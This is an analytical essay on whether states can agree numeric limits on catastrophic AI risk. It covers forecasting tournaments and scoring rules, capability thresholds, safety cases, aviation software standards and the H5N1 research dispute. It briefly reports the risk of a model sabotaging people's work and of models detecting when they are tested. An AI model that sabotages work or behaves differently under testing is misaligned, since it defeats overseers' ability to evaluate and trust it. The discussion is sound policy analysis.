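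They also argue mathematically that no practical record could expose a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. The argument depends on how organisers score forecasts. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. A 10% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. The logarithmic scores are about −0.11 and −2.3.

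Narayanan and Kapoor consider two forecasters, F and G, who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. F always reports it, but G never goes below 1%, even for an event with a chance of one in a million. F is plainly better, but they estimate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts for F to come out ahead with 95% probability under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

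Write ε for G's floor, here 0.01. The two differ only on events with a true probability *p* below ε, and on each of these F's expected advantage in logarithmic score is *p* ln(*p*/ε) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − ε)). Averaged over all events, including the 99% on which they agree, that is about ε²/4, or 0.000025 per forecast. With the Brier score it is ε³/3, which is smaller still. Narayanan and Kapoor have F and G forecast two different sets of events. Each forecaster's total then depends heavily on luck with ordinary questions, and the number of forecasts must be large enough for that luck to average out to less than F's tiny advantage. This takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, hence the hundred million and the trillion. (These are rough figures that leave out constant factors. With the constants included, the numbers are nearer two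 billion and two trillion.)

But tournaments normally put the same questions to everyone. If F and G forecast the same events, they give identical answers to every question above 1%, so luck on those questions cancels, leaving only luck on the rare events. The variance of the difference between their logarithmic scores is then about ε²/4 per forecast, the same as F's average advantage. For F to be ahead with 95% probability, her expected lead over *n* forecasts, *n*ε²/4, must be 1.645 times its standard deviation, which is the square root of *n*ε²/4. This requires about 11/ε², or roughly 110,000, forecasts. The same steps for the Brier score give about 8/ε², or 81,000. Both are roughly 100,000, a thousandth of the smaller figure in the essay and a ten-millionth of the larger.

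Only about 1,100 of the 110,000 questions are useful for the test. These concern events with a true chance below 1%, and only about five of those events happen. An organiser who could identify the rare events in advance would need only those 1,100 questions. Gross exaggeration takes fewer forecasts to detect. Suppose G gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, and by the rule of three that is enough to reject his 1% estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call the systematic overestimation of such risks "empirically undetectable".

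Their argument survives at the levels that matter for a strict limit, because the number of forecasts grows with the inverse square of the floor:

| G never goes below | Forecasts needed, logarithmic score | Forecasts needed, Brier score | Of the first figure, questions on events below the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 110,000 | 81,000 | 1,100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 billion | 810 million | 110,000 |
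| 1 in a million | 11 trillion | 8.1 trillion | 11 million |

An approval body with a limit of one in a million would want experts who can tell a risk just below the limit from one well below or above it, but no tournament will ever include enough questions to identify them. The rare events in a test would also be things like floods and bank failures, and a forecaster could be perfect on all of them and still exaggerate the risk from AI. Tetlock is now involved in a project, which Harford describes, where AI forecasters predict AI disasters that cause at least a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses. The smaller disasters at least involve AI, and people can observe them.

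Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring pushes forecasts upwards. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives a zero chance to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, and underestimates are generally penalised more than overestimates. Saying one in a million when the truth is 1% adds about eight times as much to the average penalty as saying 1% when the truth is one in a million. They conclude that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of her range, though they acknowledge in a footnote that, strictly, she does best by reporting the mean. If she thinks 1% and one in a million equally likely, the mean is about 0.5%. That is the right figure for deciding on a single training run, even if it looks high, because it is the chance, given what she knows, that the run ends in disaster. So the scoring rule doesn't seem to bias her forecast.

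Their other worries about bias are more persuasive. People who think AI will change everything are more likely to go into AI, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. In the AI safety community, they add, a high estimate has become a sign of commitment. A few years of election results would expose a forecaster who always favoured incumbents, but nothing comparable will correct an error that forecasters share about extinction.

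### Very low estimates and the chance of a mistake

Narayanan and Kapoor aim at high estimates, the kind that people cite in support of restrictions. A developer seeking approval under a strict limit would submit a very low one, which has a different weakness. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that anyone who calculates the probability of a catastrophe has really calculated it on the assumption that their own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

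P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The calculation gives only this quantity, and the reader has to estimate the others.

Suppose a developer calculates that a training run has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, and the limit is one in a million. The reasoning looks excellent, and the body thinks there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw. If it does, the body puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw therefore contributes a risk of one in a million, and the possibility that the reasoning is sound adds just under one in a billion. The total is slightly over the limit, almost entirely because of the possible flaw, so the application fails even though the developer's estimate was a thousand times below the limit. The body could accept one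 in a billion as roughly right only if it believed that the chance of catastrophe was less than one in a million even if the reasoning was flawed, and it would need a separate reason to believe that.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is generous. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that, if all journals faced the scrutiny that the top ones do, between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would end in retraction. Many flawed papers never do. Hospital staff get 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, in a setting where mistakes can kill. Ord and colleagues suggest breaking the chance that an argument is sound into three parts: that the background theory is adequate, that the model built on it is adequate given the theory, and that the calculations are right. The three multiply. For the asteroid calculation the theory is Newton's or Einstein's, and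 the first factor is nearly 1. For AI it might be the lowest of the three. If a body gave the developer's theory and model 90% each and the calculations 99%, the argument would have about a 20% chance of being unsound. If it also put the risk at one in a thousand in that case, the total would be about one in 5,000, some 200 times the limit. (These are invented figures, but one would have to be very trusting to get the answer below one in a million.)

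Ord and colleagues suggest improving on this with a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If each has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and they fail independently, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk in the original example drops to about two in a billion. Truly independent arguments would be hard to find for a training run. Two safety arguments that both assume a model behaves in use as it did in testing would fail together if it doesn't.

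The formula applies wherever people claim very small probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) raises the same objection to a physicist's figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster at a particle collider. The formula barely changes moderate estimates, though. Ord and colleagues note that allowing for error might turn 10% into 10.001%. It also lowers extremely high estimates, so MIRI's near-certainty of extinction needs some discount too. A body that took the formula seriously would find it easiest to discredit the lowest estimates, which are the ones it needs to approve anything.

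### Risk and uncertainty between states

Economists and political scientists often separate risk, where people know the distribution of outcomes, as in a lottery, from uncertainty, where they have no cases from which to construct one. Gunitsky (2026), a political scientist, places existential threats under uncertainty in *We're all going to die?*, and thinks that the percentages in the news in September 2026 were attempts to turn uncertainty into risk. He doesn't mind people giving numbers if everyone understands them as levels of personal confidence, but says they create "an illusion of precision" when read like lottery odds. He adds that the danger may still be real. Katzenstein (2025), in *An Imaginary Knowledge of the Perfect Truth Meets the Risk-Uncertainty Conundrum*, goes further and calls converting uncertainty into risk "a fruitless quest" in world politics generally.

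A single percentage doesn't show how much the expert who gave it knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests asking experts to divide their confidence between catastrophe, no catastrophe and "don't know". An expert who answers 25%, 75% and 0% is sure that catastrophe is fairly unlikely, while one who answers 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6% knows almost nothing. Yet both might report a probability of 25%, because the second expert's two small figures are also in a ratio of one to three. Two governments could therefore agree on 25% for quite different reasons. They would discover this when the first new piece of evidence arrived, because it should barely change the first expert's estimate but might change the second's a lot.

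Gunitsky gives another reason to distrust a fixed probability. He suspects that some technology executives see the risk as an engineering fault that will eventually be fixed, after which the risk will stay near zero. He compares AI to an army. An army strong enough to win wars could also overthrow its own government, so states must always work to maintain civilian control. If AI is like this, one approval before training would not be enough, and the body would need the power to keep inspecting a model and to withdraw permission.

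That doesn't show that a probability is impossible to estimate, though it seems right about inspection. Political scientists can estimate the yearly risk of a coup because they have hundreds of coups to count, even though no country has eliminated that risk. The obstacle with AI is still the lack of cases, so each government will rely on its own assumptions.

### Deciding without a number

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a body that discards the estimates still has to decide. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers often have to use imprecise, contested probabilities drawn from expert judgment, and that there is no alternative when doing nothing is itself one of the options. Suppose a government thinks a catastrophe would be a million times as bad as a training run would be good. If it weighs harms against benefits at all, it should approve the run only if it believes,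 even without writing a number down, that the chance of catastrophe is below about one in a million.

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, finds the same kind of hidden estimate in the essay itself. She notes that Narayanan and Kapoor say restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and she asks by how much. They also say that a regulator who called herself an optimist at 15% was about a thousand times too high for the label, which puts their own threshold for optimism near 0.015%. Both remarks would be hard to make without some number in mind.

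Critics of the estimates could accept all this and keep most of their case. A minister may be unable to avoid forming a private estimate, but that doesn't make it evidence or give another government a reason to adopt it. The reply establishes that every member of an approval body would have an estimate, but states need one that several governments will accept, and the reply doesn't provide it.

Hickman's stronger point is that words conceal disagreement. Collins (2018), in *How likely is "likely"?*, recounts that in 1951 the CIA's estimates office reported a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia within the year. Sherman Kent, who helped to run the office, took the phrase to mean about 65%, but when he asked the colleagues responsible for the estimates, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent later argued in *Words of Estimative Probability* for giving a few such expressions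 fixed meanings. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed how people understood them and found general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement on others. A treaty that banned training runs with a "serious possibility" of catastrophe would invite the same confusion in several languages.

Numbers also let people check one another's reasoning. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts extinction at one in a million, gives a certain AI-enabled cyberattack a 1% chance, and would raise the extinction figure to one in a thousand if the attack happened. Those three numbers can't all be right, because an event with a 1% chance can multiply the probability of anything else by at most a hundred, which would raise the sceptic's figure to no more than one in 10,000. Hickman overlooked this, but a reader can catch it because she wrote the numbers down. She also values seeing how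 estimates change over time. The Metaculus forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while newspapers were still publishing confident predictions both ways, and the invasion came on 24 February. That forecast gave a probability of ordinary size for a question with a deadline about a year away, so it is weak evidence about estimates as small as one in a million.

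### If the risk may be large

The last reply is that an unreliable estimate of 10% doesn't make the true risk small. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the original essay, asks how its authors can dismiss the forecasts as baseless and still be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. The mathematician Timothy Gowers sees ignorance as a reason to look harder. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he says he doesn't really know how worried to be, and he wants as many people as possible to think about it because the stakes are so high. He calculates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

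Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of calculation. With billions of lives at stake, they say, even a 1% risk would justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development, so the decision depends on a figure that no method supports. They compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however small the chance that he exists. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the comparison doesn't fit AI, because the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. That won't persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject those probabilities.

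The essay resolves the deadlock by placing the burden of proof on those who use high estimates to justify limits on freedom. They must defend those estimates, including against the charge of bias, so the essay sets aside the ways in which forecasters might be underestimating the risk. Russell puts the burden on the developer instead, so the two sides could agree on the estimates and still reach opposite decisions about a training run.

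Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of possible risks and do good even if the risk is negligible. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), they accept that governments drastically underinvest in protection against AI-related risks, and they cite the neglect of pandemic preparation and cybersecurity as examples of a wider failure. Englander would add that a policy should also do good if the risk is high. Better defences against pandemics and cyberattacks would do good in either case. A decision on a frontier training run probably can't, because refusing it would deprive the world of its benefits needlessly if the risk is negligible, and approving it could be a disaster if the risk is high.

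## The case for capability limits and written safety arguments

Narayanan and Kapoor would keep estimates of extinction risk out of policy. Koessler and colleagues share some of their doubts but would still give the estimates a limited role. They advise companies to define risk thresholds, use these to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions about each model mainly on its capabilities. An approval body that worked this way would need an agreed probability only while it was writing its rules. After that, inspectors would test each model's capabilities, and the results would trigger a response fixed in advance.

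### From an acceptable risk to a test

The scheme works backwards from an acceptable risk of harm to a limit on capability. Suppose that governments will let an AI model add at most one chance in 10,000 per year of an engineered pandemic (all the numbers here are invented). Analysts work out how the harm could come about and conclude that 20 groups a year might try to use the model for it. Each group's chance of success may then rise by no more than five in a million, because 20 × 0.000005 = 0.0001. The analysts estimate that a model could help a group that much if it could solve half the laboratory problems that a trained virologist can solve. That score becomes the capability threshold, and testers then only have to measure the model's score.

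The developer may still be able to go ahead with a model that scores higher. If its safeguards reliably kept 19 of the 20 groups from getting any help, the remaining group's chance could rise by 100 in a million before the total exceeded the limit. So a capability threshold usually specifies both a level of ability and the safeguards required above it. Some people use "red line" for a capability that no safeguard would make acceptable.

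Koessler and colleagues argue that even if inspectors test only capabilities, those tests should be based on risk thresholds. They consider risk thresholds more principled, since a capability matters only because of the harm it might lead to. A common limit on harm also lets a company compare biological and cyber dangers and put its safety effort where it does the most good. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) adds that defining an "unacceptable" risk forces people to decide how much risk they will accept.

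The main argument against basing decisions directly on risk thresholds is that nobody can yet evaluate them reliably. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended in 2024 that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, and their summary for the Centre for the Governance of AI still repeats this advice. They think the thresholds should play a more direct role if risk estimates improve.

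One of the three, Jonas Schuett, later surveyed other experts about thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 people in autumn 2024 how much they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents agreed that risk thresholds should inform decisions about releasing a model (1.22), but they averaged 0.00 on whether exceeding one should automatically block the release. They agreed only weakly with using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds (0.56), which is the central step in the scheme. Private-sector respondents were neutral on that step on average (−0.08, against 0.70 for everyone else).

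The survey also weakens the main reason for preferring capability thresholds. Respondents agreed that the lack of reliable ways to estimate risk makes risk thresholds hard to use (1.23), and agreed almost as strongly that the limits of existing tests make capability thresholds hard to use (1.21). The answers date from 2024, and the tests have improved since then, but so have the models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts at a workshop still worried about tests that have become too easy and models that can detect when they are being tested.

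### What governments and companies have adopted

In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed in Seoul to work on thresholds for severe AI risks. China was not among them. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), their statement lists what an assessment may consider, including a model's capabilities, its safeguards and its foreseeable misuse. Neither the statement nor the promises companies made about "intolerable" risk at the same summit contain a number.

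The European Union has since gone further. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Before putting a model on the market, a company that signs has to identify the large-scale risks, write scenarios for each one, run tests, and then model and estimate the risk. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable and, if not, adds safeguards and repeats the process. It also has to predict when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of its existing ones.

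CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code requires risk tiers to be measurable, based on capabilities and set in advance, but lets each company choose its own acceptable level. The Code calls for "state of the art" methods of estimating risk, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it doesn't define them and that experts don't agree on what they are. A company may also express its estimate in words, such as "unlikely". In a statement printed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who chaired the drafting call the safety chapter a possible starting point for global standards. It would give states a common procedure, but two companies could follow it correctly and still accept risks a thousandfold apart.

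California's SB 53, passed in 2025, specifies how severe a catastrophe must be. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, summarise its definition of catastrophic risk as the risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. The damage must come from a single incident, and the risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the law doesn't say how likely a risk must be to count as material. Jackson and colleagues paraphrase the same definition as covering risks that "could plausibly contribute" to such events, which sounds much broader. If specialists can describe one English sentence so differently, a treaty in several languages would be interpreted even less consistently. SB 53 also sets no common limit for developers to meet. According to Anterola and colleagues, it penalises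 developers only for failing to follow their own frameworks.

These frameworks differ too. In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues compared how three leading companies limit cyber risk. Google DeepMind's threshold applies when a model gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using the model. At OpenAI, a model reaches the High level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and the Critical level if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Anthropic's framework of February 2026 has no cyber threshold. Anthropic had written in an earlier edition that the exact threshold was not yet clear, and it dropped the category in the new one.

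Google DeepMind's wording refers to harm and compares the model with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's refers to what the model can do and names no comparison. Anterola and colleagues conclude that one model could reach OpenAI's High level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold. None of the wordings contains a probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds no company that states the risk it tolerates as a severity combined with a probability. OpenAI does define severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Its financial figure is hundreds of times California's.

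Companies tend to describe likelihood in words rather than numbers. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work as "very low but not negligible". In European drug leaflets, a "very rare" side effect is one that affects fewer than one patient in 10,000, while the UN's climate panel uses "very unlikely" for any probability below 10%. "Not negligible" might mean above one in a million, the level that the British nuclear regulator treats as broadly acceptable. Anthropic's rating would therefore fit almost anything between one in a million and several per cent. Anthropic presumably meant a probability towards the lower end, but a body with a limit of one in 10,000 could not tell from the rating whether to approve the model.

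### Whether capabilities are easier to agree on

The best argument for capability limits is that rival governments can run the same test. Britain's AI Security Institute has built a simulated corporate network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never completed the attack in ten attempts. Two models released that April completed it, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six. Anterola and colleagues propose that a developer should have to strengthen its safeguards as soon as a model can complete the attack at all. They think a yes-or-no boundary is harder to dispute than a success rate of, say, 5%, because nobody has to defend the number.

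Governments would still find things to dispute, including how much text a model may process during the test. Models do better when they can process more, and the testers saw no sign of the improvement levelling off. Anterola and colleagues would therefore fix the limit at 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), though a real attacker could use more.

The result of a capability test also depends on the number of attempts. Anterola and colleagues would count a model as capable only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate is above zero. They intend this rule to stop one lucky run from deciding the matter, but with the type of interval they chose (Clopper–Pearson), a single success is always enough. A model that would succeed in 5% of attempts has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and a 95% chance in 60. A government that wanted the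 model approved would therefore ask for ten attempts, while its rival would ask for 60. Ten failures in a row are also weak evidence of safety, since at 95% confidence they rule out only success rates above about 26%.

These disputes are much easier to settle than one about the probability of extinction, which gives capability limits an advantage over a probability limit, at least for cyberattacks. Technical experts could agree on a token budget and a number of attempts before anyone knew which country's model would fail, and afterwards everyone could see the result.

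It is harder to agree on why a given test result should matter. Anterola and colleagues try to translate test results into expected harm with a risk model that links capabilities to damage step by step. Under their assumptions, a company releasing a model that can complete the attack would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what open public access would create to keep the added damage below $1 billion a year. This implies that open access would add roughly $67 billion in damage a year. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If only that figure varied across its interval, the added damage from open access would range from about $13 billion to $133 billion a year. They describe many of the other inputs as their own illustrative assumptions.

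They also say that the threshold doesn't depend on this calculation, because a model's first complete attack is an important change in any case. That can't be the whole justification. Models have done many things for the first time without anyone proposing to restrict them, and a first complete attack matters because people expect harm to follow. A government that expects little harm can accept the test result but reject the threshold, so the case for the threshold still depends on an unstated judgment about risk.

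The judgment is harder still in biology, where Anterola and colleagues apply the same method and conclude that the evidence is too thin to support any number. Frameworks often use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" instead, which Jackson and colleagues say correctly identifies a worry but is too imprecise to enforce consistently. Suppose that in a trial 5% of amateurs complete a dangerous laboratory task using the internet alone, and 10% do so with help from a model. One government could say that the model doubles the danger, and another that 90% of amateurs still fail. They could also disagree about the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers measure added risk from different baselines. If the comparison group is allowed to use last year's models, the new one may add almost nothing.

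So "meaningful" is about as easy to dispute as "one in a million". States could replace the word with a score, but they would have to agree on what score makes the risk unacceptable. They would argue about this when drafting the rules and again whenever a new kind of capability appeared, but at least not about every application.

### Before the model exists, and after it fails a test

An approval body for training runs also has no model to test when an application arrives. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed strongly supported checking thresholds before a company releases a model (1.46). They supported checks during training less strongly (0.83) and were close to neutral about checks before training (0.46). A run's computing power is known in advance, and under the AI Act a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. But the experts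 agreed that computing power alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20), because it is a poor guide to what a model can do.

The body could instead approve a run in stages. The developer would stop at agreed points, such as each doubling of the computing power used, and inspectors would test the unfinished model. If it crossed a threshold, training could continue only once the required safeguards were in place. Some companies have already accepted part of this in principle. Of the twelve policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, eight say when the company would halt development, by the count that Anterola and colleagues give. (METR is a non-profit that tests AI models.)

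A developer whose model has crossed a capability threshold would have to argue that its safeguards are good enough to continue. A safety case is a written version of that argument, in which narrower claims support a main claim and evidence supports each narrower claim. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes four arguments a developer might make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even if it could do harm, or that a trustworthy AI adviser vouches for it. Capability tests support the first argument. Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer can no longer make that argument and has to rely on others that are much harder to test.

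A safety case is useful to an international body because reviewers can use it to find exactly where they disagree. A Chinese reviewer who doubts an American company's case can, for example, point to the claim that nobody can steal the model and ask for better evidence. If the two sides had only exchanged estimates of one in a thousand and one in a million, neither would know what evidence to ask for.

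But reviewers who find a gap still have to decide whether it matters. The usual definition of a safety case requires an argument that a system is *sufficiently* safe, and judging what is sufficient brings back the question of how probable a catastrophe is. Jackson and colleagues add that safety cases aren't meant to cover every risk or to estimate likelihoods. They would use risk models for part of the evidence in a safety case.

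A written safety argument can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that its writers had assumed from the beginning that the Nimrod was safe. A company that has spent billions of dollars preparing a training run would presumably be tempted to assume the same about its model.

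### How aviation treats software

Aviation regulators already regulate software, even though nobody can show that its failure rate is low enough. Engineers can use tests of the parts to calculate whether a pump or valve meets the one-in-a-billion limit. Software, however, fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, and a mistake may stay hidden until an unusual combination of events exposes it.

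*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows how little testing can establish about a program's reliability. Suppose an observer initially treats every failure rate as equally likely, then sees the program run for *t* hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*), so a billion hours without a failure would justify only even odds on the next billion. To be more confident, the observer would need strong reasons from outside the test to trust the program.

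One way to try to avoid such long tests would be to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output most versions agree on. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reject the assumption that these versions would fail independently. If they did, and each failed once in 100,000 hours, two versions would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. In experiments, separately written versions failed together more often than independence would predict, apparently because different programmers find the same problems hard. Showing by testing that the versions don't fail together would take as long as testing for the original failure rate.

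Regulators therefore accept compliance with a standard, DO-178C, instead of a probability of software failure. The standard grades software from A to E by the harm its failure could do and requires more careful work at the higher grades. Developers of grade A software, whose failure could bring down an aircraft, have to meet 71 objectives. These include tracing code back to written requirements and testing the logic behind each decision in the program. A capability threshold works in much the same way, since the harm a model could do determines which precautions its developer must take.

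The precedent shows that governments can regulate a dangerous technology without a probability, and even agree internationally on how to do it. But the approach has worked because software written this way has a good record over many years of flying, and because reviewers can read the code and compare it with its requirements. Nobody can trace the billions of numbers in an AI model back to a requirement, and no list of precautions has a comparable record with frontier models.

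The grades also depend on someone correctly judging how much harm a failure could do. On Boeing's 737 MAX, software could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic. The software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

### The dispute over dangerous viruses

Biologists argued publicly about an unmeasured probability of mass death a decade before the current argument about AI. In 2011 two laboratories, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam, made H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets. They hoped to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that such a virus could escape and start a pandemic.

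In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) estimated a 0.01 to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory did such research. They multiplied the rate of worker infections in American high-containment laboratories, about 0.2% per laboratory-year, by a roughly 5 to 60% chance that an infected worker would set off widespread transmission. They thought such a pandemic might kill between two million and 1.4 billion people. At a 0.1% chance, that comes to between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

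Fouchier (2015) replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that figures from other laboratories were a poor guide to the risk at his. His staff worked under stricter containment, with vaccination and plans for quarantine, and he counted each precaution as reducing the risk further. He estimated that his laboratory would cause fewer than one such accident in 33 billion years. The estimates differ by a factor of between three million and 33 million, far more than most forecasts of AI catastrophe do.

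Both sides had accident records and knew the virus well, so their estimates differed mostly because they compared different laboratories and gave different amounts of credit to the precautions. Applying the formula of Ord and colleagues raises Fouchier's figure sharply. If there was one chance in a thousand that his reasoning was flawed, and the risk in that case was Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure of one in 10,000, the total would be at least one in ten million per year. That is over 3,000 times his estimate but a thousandth of theirs. An approval body with a limit of one in a million would have approved the work based on this combined figure and refused it based on Lipsitch and Inglesby's.

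The US government paused funding for this kind of research in October 2014 and commissioned a long study of the risks and benefits instead of choosing between the figures. In December 2017 it lifted the pause and had a government panel review proposals case by case. The panel asked, among other things, whether the likely benefits justified the risks and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question, but it had no numerical limit to apply.

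This let research resume without agreement on a probability. Defenders of capability limits hope for the same with AI. But people then disagreed about the wording of the rules. A proposal went to the panel only if the funding agency "reasonably anticipated" that the work would create or use an enhanced pathogen of pandemic potential. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, complained that the policy gave no standard for "reasonably anticipated". In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous work of this kind until officials wrote a stricter policy.

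The panel also had authority that an international body would lack. The US government funded the research, including some of Fouchier's work in the Netherlands, so it could make review a condition of the money and change the rules when it lost confidence in them. Companies pay for frontier training runs themselves, and a government that disliked a panel's verdict could let its own company go ahead.

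## What expert forecasts of AI catastrophe are worth

A government that wants to put a number on the risk behind a capability threshold will probably ask experts for a forecast. The most ambitious attempt so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite against such numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate short-run forecasts) and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects.

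The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Extinction included any fall in the world population to below 5,000. The forecasting ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### How the tournament worked

Participants first made forecasts alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate online teams, and later merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts. Everyone submitted new individual forecasts after debating. The organisers also gave prizes for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

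Rewarding accuracy was harder, because an organiser can't wait until 2100 to pay the winners. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned three months earlier, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, that forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback comes slowly and good short-run substitutes for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

For questions about the years after 2030, the tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave her own forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. A participant who thought extinction was 10% likely but expected the experts' median to be 3% would enter both numbers, and her score would depend only on how close the 3% was to the actual median. The hope is that people who think hard about a question also learn how other careful people will answer it. Some evidence suggests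 that people who do well on this score also forecast short-run events well, but nobody knows whether that extends to events decades away.

Participants with better reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other people's forecasts, gave lower estimates of the risk. The top fifth of superforecasters put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for superforecasters as a whole. Their scores are a weak reason for an approval body to adopt that number. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts, and superforecasters scored better overall only because they were better at predicting one another. They are a small community whose members have discussed forecasting together for years, so they may already know what their friends think. Reciprocal scoring also can't expose a mistake that everyone shares, because participants score well by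 predicting that mistake. If governments used it, an official could score well by knowing what other governments had told their experts to say.

### The gap is widest for the near future

Participants gave forecasts for three dates, and the two groups disagreed most about the earliest:

| AI causes human extinction by | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% (1 in 5,000) | 0.0001% (1 in a million) | 200 |
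| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |

The forecasts for 2030 are the most relevant to an approval body, because it would be reviewing training runs that start within months. Experts and superforecasters differ by a larger factor in these forecasts than in the ones for 2100, which people usually quote. If governments allowed a total extinction risk from AI of one in 100,000 up to 2030, the median expert's estimate would be 20 times the limit and the median superforecaster's would be a tenth of it.

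Individual forecasts differed much more than the medians suggest. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts 163 forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 into yearly rates. Excluding answers of exactly zero, the lowest forecast is equivalent to about one in 100 billion for the whole period, and 5% of forecasts were below about one in a million. The 29 AI experts who answered also disagreed widely. Two gave far lower figures than the rest, whose answers ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty.

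### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion, despite the prizes. They say this would be puzzling if everyone had weighed the evidence methodically. They suggest that participants instead looked for support for what they already believed, and did so more freely on long-run questions, where they didn't risk being proved wrong soon. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

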